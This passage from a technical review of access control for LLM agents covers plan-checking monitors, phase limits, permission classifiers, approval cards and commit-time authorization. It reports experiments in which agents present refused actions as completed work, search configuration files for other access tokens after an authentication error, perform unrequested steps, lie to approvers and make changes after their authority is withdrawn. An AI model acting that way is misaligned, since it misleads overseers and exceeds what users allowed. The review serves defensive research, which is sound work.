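By default, the agent sees the plan's remaining steps but may make any call that doesn't break a rule. For instance, it may look up a second reservation just before cancelling the first. A strict mode would refuse that lookup, because the current state permits only the cancellation. Only the strict mode enforces phase limits. He and colleagues ran their experiments in the default mode, so their results show the effect of verified plans and rules about earlier calls, but not the effect of withholding tools by phase.

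The verifier also rejects any plan that contains a loop. This is awkward for work like the release, where the agent returns to editing whenever a test fails. The agent would have to plan a fixed number of rounds of editing and testing, or write a new plan after each failure.

### What full conformance means

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 involving files, documents and command-line work from a benchmark called Toolathlon. With Soteria, the agent broke no rules on any task with any model, a conformance rate of 100%. The highest rate for any comparison system was 93%. A task counted as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. By this measure, Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative for the same model and benchmark. The largest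 gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, from 46.5% to 90.4%.

The researchers measured conformance against the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor would score close to 100% even if the rules were poor. A model drafted the 98 rules, and the researchers checked them by hand, spending a few hours on each benchmark. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. If they overlooked part of the airline's policy, an agent could violate it without lowering its conformance score.

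The rules also affect the comparison of success rates. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. But without a guardrail it broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed, and excluding those tasks lowers its success rate to 11.6%. Some of these rules concern working practices, such as rereading a file after writing it, so whether Soteria improved the work depends on how much those practices matter.

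He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini:

| System | Rule violations in 50 tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 12 | 50% |
| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60% |

Checking plans beforehand prevented few violations. The monitor stopped the rest, so completed tasks no longer failed for breaking rules, and the success rate rose.

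The gain in success is also uncertain for this model. In five repeated runs that allowed three retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that doesn't use plans, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria is also expensive on these tasks because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini cost an average of 12.5 cents per task with Soteria and 3.1 cents without a guardrail.

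### Receipts instead of claims of completion

Soteria's default plan guides the agent, and its monitor can refuse a call. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares guidance and refusal. In each test, an agent manages a procurement project over 44 turns of conversation. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one halfway through, and sometimes mentions a finished step without wanting it done again. The agent must carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and the earlier steps it depends on are complete. If the agent makes a single mistake, the whole project counts as a failure.

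A program outside the agent records which steps are complete. It marks a step as done only when it receives a valid receipt, which contains the step's completion code and the number of the current work order. If the agent merely claims to have finished a step, the record doesn't change.

The researchers varied how this record reached the agent. The table gives the share of ten-step projects that Qwen3-235B completed without a mistake, with and without reasoning before each turn:

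| What the agent receives | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, and a monitor that refuses wrong steps | 98% | 95% |

An accurate record on the screen was often not enough. Without reasoning, the agent sometimes read that a step was done and then repeated it. Reasoning made the agent much more reliable, and the differences between neighbouring rows were then not statistically significant.

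The 98% success rate is partly a product of the design. The researchers calculated that an agent that had no memory and attempted every step the user mentioned would score at least 99% with the same monitor. The score therefore mainly measures whether the record is correct. When the researchers added errors to the record, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and to 6% with about 6.5.

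The system can also misidentify which step the user means. In a test where another model reworded the requests, the system still identified the right step about 98% of the time, but success with the monitor fell from 100% to 78%. Small error rates add up over 44 turns and would add up further over a ten-hour job.

The timing of refusal notices also affects whether an agent reports its work accurately. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's replies presented 70 of 86 refused attempts as completed work because the agent didn't learn of the refusal until the next turn. Telling it in the same turn eliminated the problem. Without that immediate notice, the release agent might tell its team that it had published the package when the monitor had refused the upload.

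In a version with real tools, when the user asked for a step that was blocked by incomplete prerequisites, the smaller model carried out the prerequisites without being asked and then did the step. The monitor allowed each action because it was permissible according to the record at that point. A stricter monitor, which also refused any step the user hadn't requested, raised success from 88% to 96%. An agent told to publish could open phases for itself in the same way. All these tests involved a cooperative user and no attacker, so they don't show how well the monitor would resist planted instructions.

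### Testing the phase check by itself

No ablation of ToolFence or Soteria removes only the phase check from the complete system, so their benchmark results can't show how much of the protection comes from that check. Li and colleagues did test ToolFence without its checks on arguments, and the share of successful attacks on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

They did run a smaller test in which they added the checks one at a time. It included 285 unauthorised calls:

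| Check added | Further calls blocked | Calls still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 31 | 254 |
| Correct source for each argument | 23 | 231 |
| Correct phase | 113 | 118 |
| Uses remaining | 113 | 5 |

The researchers added calls in the wrong phase and repeated calls especially for this test, which may be why the phase check appears far more important than the argument check. The two identical figures suggest that each check blocked exactly the calls they had created for it. The test shows that a phase check can catch calls that pass an argument check, but it doesn't measure how often agents would make such calls or attackers would cause them.

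Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, come closest to testing phase limits separately. Their agents handle requests from bank customers and must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. One design divides the work into phases, including verification and execution, and gives the agent a restricted set of tools in each. If the program finds that an agent has entered the execution phase without verifying the customer, it sends the agent back. Another design has no phases, but refuses any call that would change something until verification has succeeded. The results with DeepSeek-v4-Pro were:

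| Design | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added control | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Phases | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Check on each call | 0% | 49.0% |

The phase design failed because the program sometimes assigned the agent to the wrong phase, and nothing checked the call itself. For example, if the program mistakenly assigned the agent to the phase for confirming a completed request, a change could go through without verification. The other design checked all 467 attempted changes, so a perfect score is expected if the check works.

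The lower completion rate may not be due to phases alone, because the phase design also imposed an order on the customer's requests, limited retries, and made the agent respond in a particular form at each phase. With another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the phase design reduced the share of tasks with an unauthorised change from 41.7% to 11.7%, but also reduced the number of tasks completed. Each design was tested only once on each task.

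The successful design still tracks the progress of the work. Its "customer verified" record has two possible values and changes only when the verification tool succeeds. This is close to a phase limit with a reliable guard, except that the program checks the record at every call, as complete mediation requires.

### Work without fixed phases

One objection to phase limits is that open-ended work has no fixed phases, because the agent discovers what it needs to do as it works. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents in changing environments must be able to revise both their plans and their permissions. After changing code, for example, an agent has to rerun the tests, often several times. Fixed rules can also be both too strict and too loose. A rule that a payment's recipient must appear in the user's first message would block some legitimate payments but still let an attacker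 change the amount.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured how much this matters. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and each one requires the agent to change its plan because of what it finds. The agent also has to follow some instructions from outside sources, such as a website's request to log in before checking out. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the results were:

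| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No added limits | 53.3% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the tools once, at the start | 8.3% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes an initial plan and reviews departures from it | 30.0% |

These results also cast doubt on whether ToolFence's loss would be as small on other work as it was on AgentDojo, where it lost 2.0 points. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan loses little there. AgentDyn did not test ToolFence or Soteria.

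Progent's result is the most troubling for phase limits because Progent can change permissions as the task proceeds. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. The researchers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so an agent couldn't get past a mistaken refusal by asking for help, as it might in practice.

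The objection is strongest against plans that specify every step, but phases can be much broader. The four phases of the release mainly limit when the agent can publish, not how it solves the problem. It can read any part of the source code, try several fixes and return to editing any number of times without needing a permission that nobody foresaw.

Broad phases still don't help when the agent discovers it needs something outside the original permissions, such as access to a second library that contains the real bug. It then has to ask a person or a reviewer like ToolFence's. The benchmarks give little indication of how often this would happen in a ten-hour job, because their tasks are short, averaging about 3.5 steps in AgentDojo and 7.1 in AgentDyn.

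## Just-in-time access and experiments on judging what a task needs

Partway through editing, the release agent might trace the bug to a second library that its lease doesn't cover. With just-in-time access, the agent asks for write access at that point, so nobody has to grant it at the start in case it proves useful. The process has six steps:

| Step | What happens in the release | What can go wrong |
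|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent names the file it wants to change and gives a reason | It asks for the whole library |
| Check | The monitor confirms that the request is below the ceiling and suits the editing phase | The monitor has recorded the wrong phase |
| Approval | A fixed rule, a reviewing model or a maintainer decides | The approver agrees without looking |
| Issue | The control service creates a token for that file, valid for 20 minutes | The token permits more than the approver agreed to |
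| Use | The monitor checks each write against the token | The agent writes bad code to a file it may edit |
| Expiry | The token stops working after 20 minutes or when editing ends | Automatic renewal turns it into a standing permission |

If the second library were outside the ceiling, the request would fail at the check. Emergency requests follow a different route.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agents Gemini CLI and Codex can both ask the user for a specific extension of their permissions. Codex interrupts the user only when an operation would cross the boundary of its sandbox.

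The system also has to handle what an agent does after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to finish the job. That alternative may be worse. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met an authentication error and, instead of asking for permission, began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces the human approver, Claude Code turns to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

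### The first credential

The control service should issue the editing token only to the release agent, so the agent needs a credential that proves its identity before it can request any others.

Separating proof of identity from authority to act solves this problem. Surapani and colleagues stress that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to do what it asks. The first credential therefore needs to establish only identity. The platform that starts the agent can supply this credential because it has a record of which program it launched and for which job. The agent presents the credential to the control service, which looks up the job's phase and ceiling to determine what to issue.

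A thief who copied the proof of identity couldn't upload anything with it, but could make requests in the agent's name. The proof must therefore expire quickly too, and the control service should still check every request. The arrangement also depends on the platform being secure, since a compromised platform could vouch for any program.

### What cloud providers recommend

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly separates the agent's own identity, the role its software runs under, the credentials for a single call, and the identity of the user it acts for. Broad limits belong on the role and narrow ones on the call. The separation is incomplete because the role has its own permissions, which give the agent some authority from the moment it starts.

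AWS recommends giving each role a ceiling, meaning a maximum set of permissions that holds even if someone changes the role's other policies. It also recommends that credentials last 15 to 60 minutes and that extra permissions end when the operation completes or the session expires. Microsoft's guidance similarly ends extra permissions with the workflow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) notes that GitHub's access tokens for apps expire after an hour and can be restricted to named repositories and permissions. A shorter limit requires a way to revoke the token early or a proxy that controls its use.

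To decide what a role needs, AWS suggests generating its policy from logs of the access the agent has used. This works for an agent that does the same job every day, but less well for the release agent, whose next bug may be in a library it has never opened. The logs will also include any access the agent used without needing it. AWS warns against widening permissions whenever an agent reports an access error, because teams seldom remove the added permissions later.

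None of this guidance is evidence that the recommended practices work. AWS rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high but gives no figures for how much harm the advice prevents.

### Predicting permissions from the task

An alternative to relying on past usage is to judge what a task needs from its text. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) presents a dataset for testing this, with 600 written tasks for six departments of a fictional company. One pass generated the tasks, and a separate pass labelled each with the minimum permissions it required, from a list of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. A human reviewer checked 60 of the labels, and agreement was nearly perfect after disagreements had been resolved.

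*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan's follow-up, used these tasks to test three layers of control:

- A role limit contains every permission that a department may ever use.
- A classifier reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
- A set of prohibitions removes one permission from certain dangerous pairs. For example, most departments may not combine reading a database with making web requests.

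The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. All 15 together weigh 31. The figures below show how much of that weight each arrangement removed, on average, compared with giving every task every permission:

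| Control | Exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Role limit | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 84.2% |
| Role limit and classifier | 84.4% |
| Role limit, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% |

Role limits remove little because a department does many kinds of work. Engineering's limit, for instance, still has a weight of 26. The classifier accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The extra 0.2 points from the role limit come from two tasks in which it removed a permission that the task needed, so they are not a real gain.

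Those two tasks expose a weakness in the measure, which counts every permission removed, needed or not. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The percentages therefore mean little without the number of tasks that lost something they needed:

| Measure | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing a needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks given an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
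| Average weight of unneeded permissions per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 received six examples and no special training. It withheld fewer needed permissions but granted more unnecessary ones, so the choice depends on whether a stopped task or an unnecessary permission does more harm. The 84.4% figure comes from slightly stricter settings for RoBERTa-large. At those settings, the classifier and role limit together left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed.

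Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the system could be deployed only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and at least 90% of the permissions granted were necessary, averaged across the 15 types. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. When Noyan replaced the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list, 94% of granted permissions were necessary, but 18% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

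The prohibitions added nothing because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested the prohibitions without the classifier, as if an attacker had got past it. They reduced the role limits of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but lost it because the department's role limit also contained the other. A monitor that refused the second permission only after the agent had used the first would not block these tasks, but Noyan did not test one.

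### What the experiment leaves open

The system set permissions once for each task, so even a perfect classifier would give the release agent permission to publish for the whole task. A team could run the classifier again at each phase, but the classifier would need a trusted description of the phase, because an agent that wrote its own description could request any permission.

The same danger exists at the start of a task, because if the team pastes a stranger's bug report into the description, the classifier reads it too. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if someone manipulated the description. All the test tasks were legitimate, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen. The classifier also learned from the same six departments Noyan tested it on, so it may be less accurate at another company.

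Noyan labels tasks on the assumption that each has one correct set of permissions, which *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) disputes. The release agent might diagnose the bug by reading a customer's error logs, or by running the faulty version in a test environment with network access. Either method would be enough, but each needs a permission the other doesn't, so "least privilege" doesn't determine which to grant. A simple risk scale may not determine this either, since one of Microsoft's scales gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

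Larger models also leave out access that a task needs and include access that it doesn't. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports both mistakes in frontier models on AuthBench, a test in which models write the permissions for a task.

Noyan ran no agents, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a task lacks a permission it needs. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions common in companies, such as read-only files and limited network access. Under the strictest policy, the success rate fell by as much as 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by as much as 167.3%. Agents tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer, rather than stop early. A wrongly withheld permission could therefore waste hours of a long job unless the agent has an easy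 way to request it.

### Putting a price on authority

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege*, a system that gives an agent a reason to request fewer permissions. The agent starts with a small free set and pays for any others from a budget that refills over time. Its planner receives the cost of each tool and the running cost of unused permissions, and can return a permission at any time to stop the charge. The owner sets a ceiling, and a separate service issues the permissions and enforces the limits.

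The cost per minute at any time is

cost = *s* × (sum of *h* × *w* for each extra permission)

The weight *w* reflects power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out. If φ is the share of the combination that the session has already involved, then

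*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

*s* is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. The service always refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't lower *s*, because the agent may remember what it read.

In the paper's example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute. The agent reads the code for six minutes, then adds write access for another six, which raises the total to about 14 units a minute. It then releases both permissions, having used 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

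In a second example, a misdirected agent collects private repositories, one a minute. Its ninth request exceeds the budget, so the owner receives a single escalation, which grows to cover 22 repositories. The service also refuses the agent's attempts to publish anything, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to the eight repositories it has, having had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes.

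By then it could have read all eight. The budget caps the total of *w* multiplied by minutes, over any period, at the starting budget plus refills and any extra credit from the owner. This cap holds even if the planner ignores the prices, as long as the service controls every route the agent can act through. But the cap limits only exposure, not harm, and Parkinson and colleagues advise forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

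It may be hard to set a budget that suits long jobs. In the paper's examples, the budget is 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Suppose the release agent has read strangers' bug reports and is editing a public repository. Two of the three elements are present, so write access uses 3 × 3 = 9 units a minute. After refills, the budget falls by 4 units a minute and runs out after 150 minutes, halfway through the editing phase, or sooner with the surcharge for repeated requests. The figures are only illustrative, but a budget that suited a ten-hour job would restrain a misdirected agent less.

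### Do agents respond to the price?

Nobody has tested the complete system. Parkinson and colleagues call its effectiveness an open question, and their examples come from a simulation with hand-picked numbers.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of cost labels alone. The experiment gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three unnecessarily powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. An ordinary tool failed the first time the agent used it, as if its service were briefly unavailable, and worked the second time. Some agents saw a label on each tool showing its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, which they were free to ignore.

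The largest gain in tasks completed without a powerful tool was for Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
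| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then chose a powerful tool, although retrying an ordinary one would have worked. The instruction told it to retry at the same level first, which may explain why it helped more than labels alone. Labels about response time, unrelated to privilege, did not reduce the early use of powerful tools in any model.

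Even under the best arrangement, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of tasks without a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose one but often stopped after the errors, and with no extra information it completed only 19.9% of tasks. Newer models may behave differently. The experiment had no budget, no expiry and no way to return a permission, so the central idea of elastic least privilege, that an agent will return permissions to save money, remains untested.

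### How people answer permission prompts

When neither a rule nor a classifier can decide, the request goes to a person. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to figures reported in August 2026, up from 93% in Anthropic's March figures. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference gives some support to asking people about a whole phase instead of each command, though plans may simply contain more to object to.

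People also become less attentive as they review more. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the results to support making its automatic classifier the default. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code from the Copilot agent raised their approval rate by 9.1 percentage points. That study covered finished code, and approvals may have risen because the code improved, but the same reviewers became more lenient with several different agents.

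Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't always review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger may not be enough to make people careful. The sample was not representative, and participants reported their own habits.

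Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of permission prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Fatigue can also distort later decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish, so a system that learns permissions from past approvals could wrongly treat them as evidence of trust. Elastic least privilege partly shares this risk, because it proposes making an extra permission permanent once an agent has needed it in enough tasks, and a tired owner may agree.

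Automatic approval avoids fatigue, but it can misjudge what the user agreed to. In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

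### Approving one exact effect

A vague approval can cover more than the person intended. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that follows.

Their system puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The release agent's upload would go through it as follows:

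1. The agent asks to upload version 2.4.1.
2. The gateway converts the request into a standard description of the tool, its target and every argument, and computes a hash of that description.
3. It sends a card to the maintainer's phone. The card comes from the description, and any explanation by the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If the maintainer approves, the phone signs a message that contains the hash.
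5. The gateway carries out the stored request once. If the agent has changed an argument in the meantime, the gateway refuses.

Existing software often lacks these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval features of ten systems for running agents. An action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight systems where they could measure this. None of the seven systems they tested for repeated requests limited how many an agent could make in one run.

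They also compared the card with the agent's own description, using 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the description and 98% when they saw the card. In one test, the agent added a hidden recipient to an email without mentioning it in the description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description but refused it when they saw the card. The card also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

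No people took part, so these results don't show how well a maintainer would read the card. In simulations where the agent lied about its request, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% of the time when a simulated approver compared the card with the task. If the approver trusted the agent's explanation, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. The phone added no measurable protection over an equally faithful card on the agent's own machine, though the tests never let an attacker control that machine's display.

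A card that accurately describes a request can still be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a project's set-up script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains to run. Even if a person approves the exact command, its effect can change unless the approval also covers the script's exact contents. Similarly, a maintainer who sees only a commit hash can't tell whether the code is good.

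The gateway also can't prevent approver fatigue, but it limits how often an agent can make requests and locks the agent out after three refusals. In the simulations, where the researchers assumed the approver's error rates, these limits reduced the success rate of repeated requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

Letting a person approve similar actions in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Kodathala and colleagues let the approver allow a limited number of later actions for a limited time, with the recipient fixed and any amount capped. They tested this against an agent that tried to redirect a later action to a new recipient. Offering the option reduced successful attacks from 20% to 0% with a fairly attentive simulated approver, but increased them from 30% to 70% with a careless one, because one careless approval also covered the later actions. A just-in-time permission that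 lasts 20 minutes carries the same risk if the agent can use it more than once.

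## Experiments in which authority is withdrawn during a task

Even an approval for one exact action can become invalid before the agent acts on it. Suppose the release agent checks the maintainer's approval at 17:40, finds it valid, and starts writing release notes. At 17:42 the maintainer spots a flaw in the fix and revokes the approval. The agent doesn't check again before uploading the package at 17:43, so it acts without authorisation.

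When something changes between a program's checking it and acting on it, programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged. When they merged pairs of calls into single tools, the average gap between the check and the action in one environment fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A badly timed change is then less likely but still possible, and an agent on a long job may leave hours between checking and acting.

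To close the gap, the system must check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step at the *commit point*, the last moment when it can still withhold an action's lasting effect. A database can do this by locking the approval record during both operations, so that any revocation happens either before the check or after the change.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule for that moment, *commit-time authorization*. At the commit point, at least one justification must be complete, current and specific to the exact effect. A complete justification can have five parts:

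| Part | In the release |
|---|---|
| A live grant | The maintainer's approval hasn't expired, and nobody has revoked it |
| Current premises | The branch is still at commit 9e41c7, as it was when the maintainer approved |
| Ready dependencies | The build service has signed a passing test result |
| A binding to the exact effect | The approval covers this package, version and registry |
| An eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the run that is making the request |

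Every policy must require the grant and the binding, and whoever writes the policy decides which other parts an action needs. Zhang and Zhang similarly require a single lease to cover everything an action does. Santos-Grueiro's rule extends this requirement to the facts behind the approval.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a ticket's version number rises with each edit. Someone gives approval 3 at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it.

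| Evidence | Live grant? | Matches version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| The grant from approval 3 and the version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes |

A program that checks each part separately would accept the last row, because different approvals can supply different parts, even though no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands. The correct rule requires a single approval to supply every part. If approval 4 were live, it would be enough by itself, whatever had happened to approval 3. Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, can enforce this rule by requiring all the parts to carry the same identifier. In a test without that requirement, the unauthorised change went through. Santos-Grueiro observed this mixing of parts from different approvals only in cases constructed to show it.

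CommitGate checks the justification before it sends a request, and the service that makes the change checks it again when committing the change. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that if every change goes through such a service, no change takes effect without a valid justification. The proof covers a mathematical model of the system, not its Python code. It also can't guarantee that the policy lists every fact that matters.

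Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar design on 10,302 simulated requests, of which 4,403 became invalid after the first check. The first check alone necessarily let through all 4,403. Adding a full check at the commit point blocked them all and allowed all 5,899 valid requests. A final check that covered only the action missed 2,665 invalid requests, and one that covered only the state of the authority missed 1,719.

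But on a separately written set of 2,560 attacks, Shu's system let through 25%, because some of them broke conditions that its policy didn't record. Checking at the right moment doesn't stop attacks of that kind. Shu's version of Santos-Grueiro's rule let through 44.5%, though Santos-Grueiro objects that Shu used a different policy and a different service to make the changes.

### When another service holds the approval

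The registry can lock its own records while it accepts a package, but it can't lock the team's approval records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use *reservation*:

1. Just before the upload, the approval service checks the full justification.
2. It issues a reservation for that exact upload, with an expiry time, the expected version of whatever the action will change, and a number that it never reuses.
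3. The registry checks the reservation, records its number as used and accepts the package, all in one step.

The registry doesn't contact the approval service in the last step, so a reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If a reservation's lifetime is τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, it can last at most

τ + 2ε

Suppose the reservation's lifetime is 10 seconds and each clock can be wrong by 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is ahead and the registry's clock is behind. The approval service issues the reservation when its clock shows 17:42:00.0, though the true time is 17:41:59.9. The registry's clock reaches the expiry time of 17:42:10.0 when the true time is 17:42:10.1, so the reservation lasts 10.2 seconds. If the maintainer revokes the approval just after the service issues the reservation, the upload can still go through for nearly all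 of that time. To make revocation immediate, the approval service would have to be able to cancel the reservation, or both services would have to coordinate the commit.

In one experiment, a ticket service and a separate approval service handled 300 requests from five models. When a revocation came after the last check but before the change, the reservation system refused the change every time. The other four arrangements all let it through, including two that had just reread both services' records. The models only had to copy out a prepared request, so these results concern the checks, not the models. Every revocation here came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation after a reservation was issued only with a simulated clock. A reservation issued at tick 10 and set to expire at tick 12 still worked after a revocation at tick 11, but failed at tick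 13.

CommitGate adds little delay. Its first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than the same check in a simpler program with the same policy and reservations, and the whole process took less than a millisecond longer on average. This comparison excludes the time taken by reservations, since both programs used them. The whole process typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds an agent may spend choosing its next action.

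If the lifetime is too short, some requests arrive too late. In cloud tests where sixteen workers each changed a different record, a lifetime of 300 milliseconds was enough for more than 99% of requests. A longer lifetime didn't help when all sixteen tried to change the same record. Only one succeeded each time, because its change made the version in the other fifteen reservations out of date.

### Whether agents notice a change

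Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents respond when their authority changes partway through a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks in which they had to read records, prepare a change and then make it. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first attempt to prepare or make the change, the test program either withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. It made two such alterations to each task, in separate runs, which gave 36 runs per model for each of three arrangements:

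- The agent received no signal.
- A factual notice arrived with the result of the preparation step.
- The agent had a tool that it could use at any time to check the status of its authority.

The table shows how often the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change when the service didn't enforce the rule:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
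|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Anthropic's service refused many of Fable's requests under its cybersecurity rules, so Fable's figures cover only the runs that the service didn't refuse. Because it refused some tasks more often than others, those runs are not a representative sample.

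The results without a signal partly reflect the experiment's design. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could reveal that its authority had been withdrawn, so any agent that finished the task acted without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the withdrawal by reading the records again. GPT still made an unauthorised change in 8 of those 14 runs, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in 6 of the 11 it answered. These failures are better evidence of how the models behave, and they show that the models often acted on what they had read earlier.

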